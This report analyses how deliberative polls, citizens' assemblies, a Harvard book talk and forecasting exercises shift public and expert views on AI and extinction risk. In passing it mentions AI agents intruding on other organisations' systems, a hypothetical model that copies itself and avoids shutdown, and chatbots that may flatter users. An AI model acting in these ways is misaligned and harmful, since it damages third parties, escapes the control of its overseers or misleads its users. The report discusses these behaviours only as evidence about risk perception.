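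| Past accidents | Many | A few famous ones | A few | Minor incidents |

Expert agreement probably matters most. In the climate poll, participants moved toward factual statements that scientists broadly accept and became more worried. A briefing on AI can also establish some facts, such as the recent cases of agents breaking into other organisations' systems, but it cannot establish the probability of extinction, because experts disagree about it. NASA's organisers simply told participants that the chance of impact was 10% or 50%. None of the asteroid scenarios went below 10%, so they don't show how people would respond to a 1% or 0.1% chance.

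On that question, a forum on AI would be more like South Korea's forum on nuclear power, in which two camps rebutted each other. Participants there barely changed how important they considered safety, and most of the undecided sided with the camp that promised electricity.

The lack of a major AI accident may be less of an obstacle to deliberation than it seems. South Koreans voted to finish two reactors six years after Fukushima, while Americans overwhelmingly wanted a better defence against asteroids, which have not killed large numbers of people in recorded history. Visible damage probably does help deliberation on climate, because participants can connect a heatwave they remember with a policy. It is harder for people to connect trouble they have had with a chatbot to extinction.

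The cost of prevention may explain the contrast between the reactors and the telescope. A telescope is cheap, and nobody makes money from asteroids. Some precautions against AI catastrophe resemble the telescope, such as paying independent evaluators to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and an assembly would probably support them by a wide margin. Stopping the development of more powerful models is more like cancelling Shin-Gori, because companies have already spent the money, towns expect the jobs, and the public would lose something it wants.

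Faced with that kind of choice, South Korea's participants chose a compromise between the two sides, finishing the reactors under construction and building fewer later. Members of an AI assembly might well be drawn to a similar compromise. It was a reasonable way to limit nuclear risk, because two more reactors of a familiar type add a fairly small and predictable amount. With AI it could be much riskier, because the model already in training might be the first one that people can't control.

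## Talks and structured debates about extinction from AI

NASA's organisers could tell participants how likely an asteroid was to hit Earth, but nobody can do the same for an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists expert estimates from 0% (Yann LeCun) to about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky).

Three exercises have asked people to estimate the chance of extinction from AI before and after hearing arguments about it. One was a book talk with a public audience. The other two, a forecasting tournament and a long structured debate, involved forecasters and specialists. None was a mini-public, but they give the most direct evidence so far on whether arguments change people's beliefs about this risk.

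### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a lecture at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spent about 13 minutes arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

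The audience answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the responses of the 89 people who completed it both times. The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

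Respondents were also asked whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The wording comes from a 2023 statement signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer after the event, six gave a lower one and 54 didn't change. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which is misleading because a median can jump a whole range when a few people cross a boundary. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a net change of about two people. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%, or about 11 people.

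The size of the shift depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
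| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. That could be true, but there were only ten experts. If each had the same 22% chance of moving up as people who knew "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would move up (0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08).

The survey also asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who found the talk eye-opening might have underestimated what they knew beforehand and answered "a little", which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are.

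### Limits of the Harvard result

The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and most were already worried when they arrived. Before the talk, 93% of them accepted a statement that 70% of American voters had agreed with in 2023 and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with in 2024. Only four of the 89 respondents were undergraduates. The question's assumption that companies would carry on unimpeded may also have raised estimates. Someone who expects strict regulation could answer 70% to this question and still put the actual chance at 5%.

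Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left because they found Soares unconvincing, the effect measured among the 89 who remained would be too large.

Soares, the main speaker, was also an author of the study and the book. Kestin's questions made the event more balanced than a lecture, but no opposing expert was there to rebut him, and the audience didn't discuss the arguments in small groups. An hour-long event with LeCun might have moved the same newcomers just as far in the opposite direction.

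There was no control group either. News is unlikely to explain a change over a single evening, and careless answers would have moved down about as often as up. Social pressure is harder to rule out, as it was in Satakunta, even though the poll was anonymous. Organisers could test this by randomly assigning half of those who sign up to hear a sceptic instead. They would also need to survey both halves again some weeks later, since Kestin and Soares report no follow-up.

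### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer exercise from June to October 2022. According to Williams, who reported results with the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Superforecasters have a record of accurately predicting near-term events, such as foreign elections. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

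Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, which produced more than five million words. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

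After these discussions, the median AI expert still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds.

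Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think the participants were partly looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. This is easier to do with a forecast for 2100, because forecasters won't be held to account if they are wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This is weak evidence of bias on its own, since a person can honestly believe that the danger will come later. They also overestimated how worried the other participants would be, which is stronger evidence.

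Some participants blamed the format. In the discussion below the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the question. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads, and a third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. According to the same discussion, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out.

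#### Checking the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions with outcomes for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be answered. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

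The AI results don't establish that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both also got things wrong on subjects such as green hydrogen. Participants with better short-run records didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. The AI results do weaken one reason for low estimates, the belief that very capable AI is a long way off, but they are much weaker evidence about whether such AI would kill anyone.

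### Eight weeks of structured debate

Critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI, or that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a debate in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to say more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

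The sceptics began by reading the case for concern. Over the eight weeks, participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views before looking for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their minds. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

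The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |

The gap between the two groups' estimates shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered theirs, and the debate explains little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they were responding to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a fact relevant to the dispute itself, about how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates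 for reasons other than a typing error and four lowered them.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the other side's own account. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the sceptics' summaries omitted one argument, made by a concerned participant, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. This is the reverse of the sceptics' own main argument, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

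The choice between these two starting points can affect the estimated probability of catastrophe more than any fact about AI. Suppose five independent things each have a 50% chance of going wrong. If all five must go wrong to cause a catastrophe, its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, but if all five must go right to prevent one, its probability is about 97%.

The groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in wellbeing. Much of their dispute was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and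 the median sceptic by 2450.

Participants also looked for evidence that would bring them together sooner. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In expectation, learning whether this would happen would close only about 5% of the gap. Karger says the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but it would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. They distrusted long chains of theory and wanted demonstrations. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents intruded on other organisations' systems are probably closer to what would persuade them than another 80 hours of debate.

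### Why newcomers move and experienced opponents don't

A single talk can shift a newcomer's estimate more because that estimate rests on less evidence. Suppose a speaker argues for a 95% chance of catastrophe, and a listener's current estimate of 50% rests on as much evidence as three such talks. If the listener gives every talk equal weight, the new estimate is (3 × 50 + 95) ÷ 4, or about 61%. A listener whose 50% rests on the equivalent of 20 talks rises only to about 52%. These invented numbers produce rises of 11 and 2 points, close to those at Harvard among people who had heard a little and a great deal, respectively.

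However, if talks like this one raised estimates permanently, people who had already heard a great deal about the topic should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the two groups. The well-informed may have since heard good counterarguments, or the effect of earlier talks may have worn off. Newcomers may also come to an event like this only if they are already unusually worried.

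Another difference is that the Harvard audience mostly heard one side, while in the structured debate a prepared opponent answered every argument. Participants in the debate could therefore hear many new arguments and still have no reason to change their views in either direction. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a 2025 study by Field, which found that experts disagree partly because some are less familiar with the main AI safety arguments. Exposure to these arguments may therefore matter only up to a point, and the sceptics in the debate may already have passed it.

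Selection probably matters as much as either of these. The institute chose the sceptics because they still put the risk below 1% after months in the tournament, so people whom the usual arguments could easily persuade were less likely to qualify. Some of the concerned participants worked on AI safety for a living, and a large drop in their estimates might have made their jobs look less important.

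People also take cues from those they trust. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their peers would change their minds. A retired person at a book talk can change an anonymous answer unnoticed, whereas a debater has spent weeks defending an estimate to colleagues.

Experts are not unusually stubborn about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their academic opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their original theory, though many came away with a more nuanced one.

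Members of a mini-public would mostly resemble the newcomers, so their estimates could change a lot. They should hear a balanced panel, in which case the average estimate might change much less than it did at Harvard, and some members would probably lower theirs.

### Probability and priority

The form of the question also affects the estimates. In a survey of college graduates that ran alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages, according to the discussion below the institute's announcement. The Harvard survey used percentages, and its lowest range was "under 5%". The median AI expert and the median superforecaster in the tournament would both have chosen that range, although their estimates differed eightfold. The survey would also have missed a sceptic's move from 0.1%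 to 1%.

None of the three exercises measured how people rank extinction against present-day harms. The Harvard question came closest, but it compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and people could endorse all three. Someone could strongly agree with it and still want the government to deal with lost jobs first. The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues suggests that this combination of views is common.

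People can give a low estimate of the risk and still treat it as a high priority. Many of the sceptics thought their own numbers were worryingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. Even the sceptics' final estimate of 0.12% comes to nearly ten million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. Members of an assembly who reasoned this way could disagree about the probability as widely as these two groups did and still vote for the same precautions.

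## How robust the shifts are

If an assembly voted for strong precautions against AI, opponents could dismiss the result by saying that the members were unusual people, that the organisers had steered them, that they would change their minds within months, or that reading a leaflet would have had the same effect. Researchers have tested all of these objections, though mostly on subjects other than AI.

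### Who turns up

Most people invited to deliberate don't go. For Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in four countries, and 5,476 of them were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and put the other 1,502 in the control group, according to Chang and colleagues. The table shows the share of each group that remained at the end. The last column gives the number of proposals, out of 36, on which participants and controls already differed significantly before the event.

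| Country | Invited | Took part | Turnout | Controls who finished | Differences at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1,061 | 336 | 31.7% | 76.7% | 3 |
| Germany | 1,005 | 402 | 40.0% | 81.1% | 13 |
| Spain | 940 | 414 | 44.0% | 77.7% | 2 |
| United States | 968 | 393 | 40.6% | 61.2% | 1 |
| **Total** | **3,974** | **1,545** | **38.9%** | **73.8%** | **19 of 144** |

Everyone in the control group had also said they were interested, which was a good choice because it removed one obvious difference between the groups. Chang and colleagues write only that the organisers "assigned" people to the groups, without mentioning a lottery. If the assignment was random, the original groups of 3,974 and 1,502 would be alike on average, even in ways that no survey measures. But the people who remained at the end might still differ, because a weekend of discussion deters many more people than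 a second questionnaire does.

This can produce an apparent effect even when deliberation does nothing. Suppose 39% of each group follow AI news closely, the news raises their support for some proposal by one point, and nobody else changes their mind. If only the news followers attend, the participants' average rises by one point. If all the news followers in the control group answer the second survey, along with enough other people to reach 74%, the control group's average rises by 39 ÷ 74, or about 0.53. The difference in differences is then 0.47, which would have counted as statistically significant in Spain.

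The usual remedy is to survey everyone invited, whether or not they attended, and compare them with the whole control group. If deliberation raises support by one point among the 38.9% who attend, the average among everyone invited rises by 0.389 points, and dividing that by the turnout recovers the one point. The Meta forum's organisers sent the second survey only to invited people who had attended, so nobody knows whether the opinions of the other 2,429 changed. Even if everyone had answered, the remedy would have widened the margin of error in the American sample from about 0.5 points to about 0.9.

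The organisers reply that the participants were highly representative of their countries. YouGov weighted participants and controls separately to match the population by age, gender and education. This can correct for a surplus of graduates, but not for curiosity about AI or trust in technology companies, which YouGov didn't use as weights. Everyone in the sample had also chosen to join an online panel.

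Comparing the two groups' first answers is a more useful check. Chance alone would produce about two differences in 36 proposals. Brazil, Spain and the United States had roughly that many, but Germany had 13. The difference-in-differences estimate doesn't correct for the tendency of chance gaps to close on their own. Five of Germany's eight significant effects were on proposals where the two groups' first answers differed, and in all five the gap narrowed or reversed. The German results therefore deserve less confidence than the others.

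The forum's largest effect doesn't have this problem. Brazilian participants started less willing than the controls to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, and then became even less willing.

The 2021 climate poll used a better panel, which NORC recruits at random. Even so, of the 7,980 people assigned to deliberate who completed the first survey, only 962 attended every session and completed the second. Participants received $300 and help with internet access and childcare. That brings in people who would otherwise find it hard to attend, but probably not many who have little interest in the subject.

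Self-selection could distort the results of a forum on catastrophic risk more than those of one on chatbots. At the Harvard book talk, nearly everyone who completed both surveys already believed before it began that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. An organiser could reduce this problem by inviting people to discuss "a national issue" and naming the issue only after they have agreed to come.

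### The agenda, the briefing and the experts

A sponsor can strongly influence a forum's result before it begins. Meta chose the countries for its forum, which asked what principles should guide how generative AI engages with users. Participants could answer that chatbots should be duller or more honest, but they had no way to say in the survey that companies should stop making AI more powerful. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, which is a good protection against slanted arguments but not against a narrow question.

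The choice of topics can even decide which way opinion seems to move. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, analyse the first America in One Room poll, which brought 523 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. They combined answers to the 26 most polarised questions into a single liberal-to-conservative score. The overall score moved left because participants moved left on immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy, but they moved right on the economy, so a poll on that topic alone would have shown a shift to the right.

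The researchers acknowledge that deliberation can move people either way depending on the issues. A forum on AI could make people warmer towards the technology if it covered medical diagnosis, and more worried if it covered agents that break into computer systems. Either shift would be genuine, but it would not show how deliberation in general affects opinion about AI.

In March 2021, researchers in Finland used an online mini-public on pandemic restrictions to test the influence of experts. Seventy people took part for the whole weekend. Half questioned a law professor and a sociologist on the first day and two health experts on the second, and the other half did so in the opposite order. The law professor and the sociologist were more critical of strict measures, while the health experts wanted more of them.

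The order in which people heard the two sides made no clear difference in the end. On an index of support for restrictions that ran from 0 to 50, the changes in the two halves of the group differed by less than a point on each day. Only one question showed the pattern the researchers had expected. On that question, people who met the health experts first became keener on binding rules instead of recommendations, then moved back after hearing the other side.

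The Finnish researchers conclude that this dispels some of the worry that experts dominate mini-publics. That seems fair for a balanced panel, since everyone had heard both sides by the end, but the experiment is much weaker evidence about a forum that leaves one side out. It could also have missed a sizeable effect. If individual changes on the index had a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 35 would be nearly 4 points.

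The experts had a clearer influence on what people talked about. Participants asked the health experts about vaccination and new variants, and the law professor and the sociologist about emergency powers and the side effects of restrictions. For a citizens' assembly, this could matter more than a change in attitudes, because members write their recommendations about what they have discussed. Members who question a privacy lawyer and a labour economist will probably write about privacy and jobs, even if neither expert changes anyone's mind. The Swiss assembly's request for money for Apertus, a model its hosts had helped build, fits this pattern.

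Newig's *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* reviews 92 empirical studies that bear on expert influence. For AI, an experiment that varied the agenda would be more useful. Organisers could give a randomly chosen half of the small groups a briefing with an extra page on loss of control, then record how often each half raised the subject and where they ranked it.

### How long the changes last

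Opinions that change during deliberation often change back. By July 2020, ten months after the weekend in Dallas, participants' policy scores had largely returned to where they started. The event had no clear lasting effect on their opinions compared with those of the 844 people in the control group.

The 2021 climate poll had a more complicated result. Its researchers surveyed participants and controls again in October 2022, about a year after the event. The table gives average scores on the 27 most divisive questions for the 845 participants and 574 controls who answered all three surveys. A score of 0 is the most favourable to climate action and 10 is the least.

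| | Before (August 2021) | After (September 2021) | A year later (October 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3.74 | 3.30 | 3.75 |
| Control group | 3.97 | 3.98 | 4.29 |

A year later, participants were almost exactly where they had started, but the control group had become less favourable to climate action. The difference in differences was −0.45 straight after the event and −0.31 a year later, so roughly two-thirds of the effect survived. The remaining effect was small, about a third of a point on an eleven-point scale, and would not have been visible without a control group.

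Participants in the climate poll rated their agreement with the statement that failing to deal with climate change would threaten human life on Earth within the next century. Their agreement rose from 7.1 to 7.6 out of 10 between the first two surveys, while the control group's fell from 7.0 to 6.7. These answers are better evidence than those about worry that deliberation can raise absolute concern about a distant disaster, at least when experts broadly agree. Changes in beliefs about climate change helped explain people's political preferences in 2022, which suggests some of the rise lasted.

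Smaller studies have had mixed results. A one-day poll on energy in Idaho found few significant changes in average attitudes, either among 61 people surveyed straight afterwards or among 44 surveyed eight months later. A programme that paired climate sceptics with climate advocates for weekly meetings brought their views closer together, and the change was still there three months later. Repeated meetings may well have more lasting effects than a single weekend, but a change is also much more likely to last three months than a year.

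Fishkin and colleagues don't think reversion undermines a deliberative poll. The poll is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, and afterwards participants forget some of what they heard and go back to their usual friends and news sources. This is a good answer for a parliament that wants advice on a bill it will vote on next month, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants a mini-public to support an AI slowdown that might have to last years, since the members could stop supporting it within a year.

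#### Lasting effects on votes and interest

Effects on political engagement seem to last longer than effects on opinions. In October 2020, a year after the Dallas weekend, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Participants were also following the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to, and knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress. That knowledge had not increased by the end of the weekend, so they must have learned it later on their own.

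A gap of 24 points is far larger than most political scientists would expect from one weekend, and some of it may have existed before the event. Fishkin and colleagues built a model that predicted people's votes from their characteristics and opinions before the event. The model predicted most participants' votes well, and underestimated support for Biden mainly among people with policy views slightly left of centre. The researchers also found that the gap was not explained by differences in who dropped out of the two groups, or by participants judging the government's handling of the pandemic more harshly.

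In the climate poll, deliberation strengthened the connection between people's concern about climate change and their political choices. Among people who said in 2022 that climate was extremely important to their vote, participants were about 10 points more likely than controls to want a Democratic Congress. There was no such difference for crime or democracy, which the event hadn't covered. The researchers also estimate that the event increased worry, belief and knowledge about climate change, and that these increases made climate more important to people's votes a year later. This estimate relies on the hard-to-check assumption that nothing else, such as a strong interest in climate news, caused both the earlier and the later increases.

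The distinction could matter a lot for AI. An assembly member might forget the case for a particular safety rule within a year but still read about AI and vote with it in mind. That would give AI more political weight, but the member might vote either for a candidate who promised to prevent extinction or for one who promised to protect jobs.

### Reading, listening and talking

An experiment in and around New Haven, Connecticut, suggests that reading the briefing materials does not produce most of the change in participants' opinions, so governments could not save the cost of the weekend by posting the materials to everyone instead. *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects* (2010), by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports the experiment, a deliberative poll on two local issues, airport expansion and a plan for towns to share property tax revenue.

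All 133 participants received briefing materials on both issues. The researchers then randomly assigned each small group to discuss one issue first, and surveyed everyone before they moved on to the other. At that point, people who had discussed revenue sharing had changed their views on it dramatically, while people who had only been briefed on it had not changed theirs at all, according to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*. So the session itself must have caused most of the change. It included questions to experts as well as discussion, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from talking to other participants.

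Discussing the airport had a smaller effect, probably because people already knew the arguments. The main local newspaper had published 74 articles about the airport in the previous year but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. AI in public services was more like revenue sharing when the Norwegians deliberated on it in 2022. As of autumn 2026, after months of headlines about slowdowns and misbehaving agents, AI risk in general is probably more like the airport. A forum held now may produce smaller shifts than the older ones, except on technical questions that newspapers seldom cover.

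Deliberation in New Haven also made people's rankings more orderly, which matters for identifying a group's priorities. Suppose three members rank preventing catastrophe (C), protecting jobs (J) and protecting privacy (P).

- The first member prefers C to J and J to P.
- The second prefers J to P and P to C.
- The third prefers P to C and C to J.

Two of the three then prefer C to J, two prefer J to P, and two prefer P to C, so the group has no top priority. This can't happen if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that they all see the options as lying along a single line and like each one less the further it is from their favourite. J-PAL reports that the sessions made people's preferences more likely to be single-peaked, particularly on revenue sharing.

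Reading can still teach people facts. In *Mini-Public's Statements and Media as Transmitters of Deliberative Judgments*, Leino, Jäske and Setälä (2025) studied a citizens' jury on forests and climate change in Finnish Lapland. They randomly assigned other residents of the region to read the jury's statement, a news story about the jury, or nothing. The statement increased readers' knowledge, but the news story had mixed effects on knowledge and seems to have made people regard forest management as less legitimate. The story focused on the jury's most controversial proposals, such as limits on felling young forests, and left out the background. A newspaper might well cover an assembly on AI the same way, so most of the public would read about its most alarming proposal without the reasons behind it.

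#### Chatbots in place of a discussion group

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, instead of deliberating in a group. Three-quarters of them discussed policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including the American part of Meta's chatbot forum. The rest, a control group, talked about travel. The researchers then compared the changes in opinion on 65 proposals with the changes in the original polls.

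After the policy conversations, average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as after deliberation, both on general political questions and on the questions about chatbots. The travel conversations had no such pattern, so chatbot use alone doesn't explain it. The policy conversations averaged only about 10 minutes. If such short conversations reproduce part of the pattern, arguments and information probably account for a fair amount of the shifts in a deliberative poll. The models may also have learned some of those arguments from documents about the original polls.

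The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the original polls but hardly changed after the conversations with chatbots. Bringing people's views closer together may therefore require discussion with other people. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, though they haven't confirmed this.

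The researchers propose the comparison to check whether a chatbot's influence on its users is healthy. They argue that deliberative polling is a fair process whichever way opinions move. The weakness for AI policy is that if a poll's agenda leaves out catastrophic risk, a chatbot could do well on the benchmark without mentioning it. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that polls on a subject that changes as fast as AI soon go out of date, and the poll on chatbots was already about two years old.

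### Small samples, many questions and the wish to please

Small studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect. In the hypothetical poll with 50 people in each group, an estimate would have to reach about 0.8 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.3, any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least two and a half times the true effect. This is a reason to be careful with striking results from groups the size of the Finnish and Swiss assemblies.

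Conversations within small groups make the problem somewhat worse. Suppose groups have ten members and 5% of the variation in opinion change is between groups. The variance of the participants' average is then 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as large as it would be if everyone had changed independently, and its margin of error is about 20% wider. The significance tests in the Meta report are ordinary t-tests, which don't account for this.

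The Meta forum's size is a strength, but its researchers tested 144 effects. Thirty were significant at the 5% level. Ten of those were also significant at the 1% level, where one or two would be expected by chance, and four at the 0.1% level, where fewer than one would be expected. Three of those four were about chatbots using people's past conversations, with or without their knowledge. The fourth was the German effect on national sources, which is doubtful because the two groups already differed at the start. The finding about consent therefore looks solid, but many of the weaker results could be due to chance.

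Participants may also give the answers they think the organisers want, because they have received money and attention and usually enjoyed the event. Meta's participants rated their event 8 out of 10 or higher in every country, and some may have answered more favourably about AI out of gratitude to the company for asking their opinion.

Several results suggest that politeness to the organisers can't explain all of the shifts. In New Haven, participants who hadn't yet discussed revenue sharing were at the same event and were due the same $200 as those who had, but their views on it didn't change. In Dallas, participants moved right on one subject and left on four others, which they would be unlikely to do just to please the organisers. In the Finnish mini-public on the pandemic, 96% completely rejected the suggestion that they had felt pressure to agree with others. However, that question was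 about pressure from other participants, and people may not notice pressure from organisers.

The suspicion that participants changed their answers to please the organisers is harder to dismiss when the organisers' hopes are obvious, as they would be if the forum were run by an AI company or by people who campaign against human extinction. Having the two run it jointly would help. So would measuring what participants did some months later, such as whether they had donated to a cause or written to a politician, because few people would go to that much trouble to please a host they had met once.

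### Shifts on AI that anyone has repeated

The best replication of a shift on AI comes from within the Meta forum, where participants in the four countries deliberated separately on the same proposals. Both shifts on consent to the use of past conversations were in the same direction in all four countries, and each was statistically significant in three.

Other shifts went in opposite directions in different countries. Relative to the controls, Brazilians became more opposed to letting people use a chatbot in their relationships without telling the other person, while Germans became less opposed. Brazilians also moved against having chatbots give international organisations' views when these conflict with local ones, while Spaniards moved in favour. All of these effects were statistically significant, so a forum held in only one of these countries could have produced a significant result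 that was reversed in another.

Results have also differed between forums. In 2023, the share of participants who thought chatbots would make people less lonely rose in all four countries, only slightly in Brazil but by 10.6 points in Spain. A year later, participants in Meta's forum on agents became less convinced of this, though that forum covered five other countries and a different subject.

The result repeated most often is that people feel better about AI after deliberating. This happened in both Meta forums and the Swiss assembly, but at least two of the three have no published control-group answers. *DeliberationBench* provides some independent support for the American shifts on specific chatbot proposals, though it repeated only the questions, not the deliberation.

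Nobody seems to have published a follow-up survey of participants in any deliberative poll on AI. The second and last survey for the Meta forum came straight after the event. Researchers could still survey its 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls again. Chatbots have changed a great deal since 2023, but for both groups, so comparing the groups would still show whether a weekend of deliberation had a lasting effect.

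The evidence on extinction is even weaker. The rise in estimates at Harvard comes from a single evening. Experienced forecasters and specialists, by contrast, barely changed their estimates on two occasions, the 2022 tournament and the 2023 debate, though these shared an organiser and some participants.
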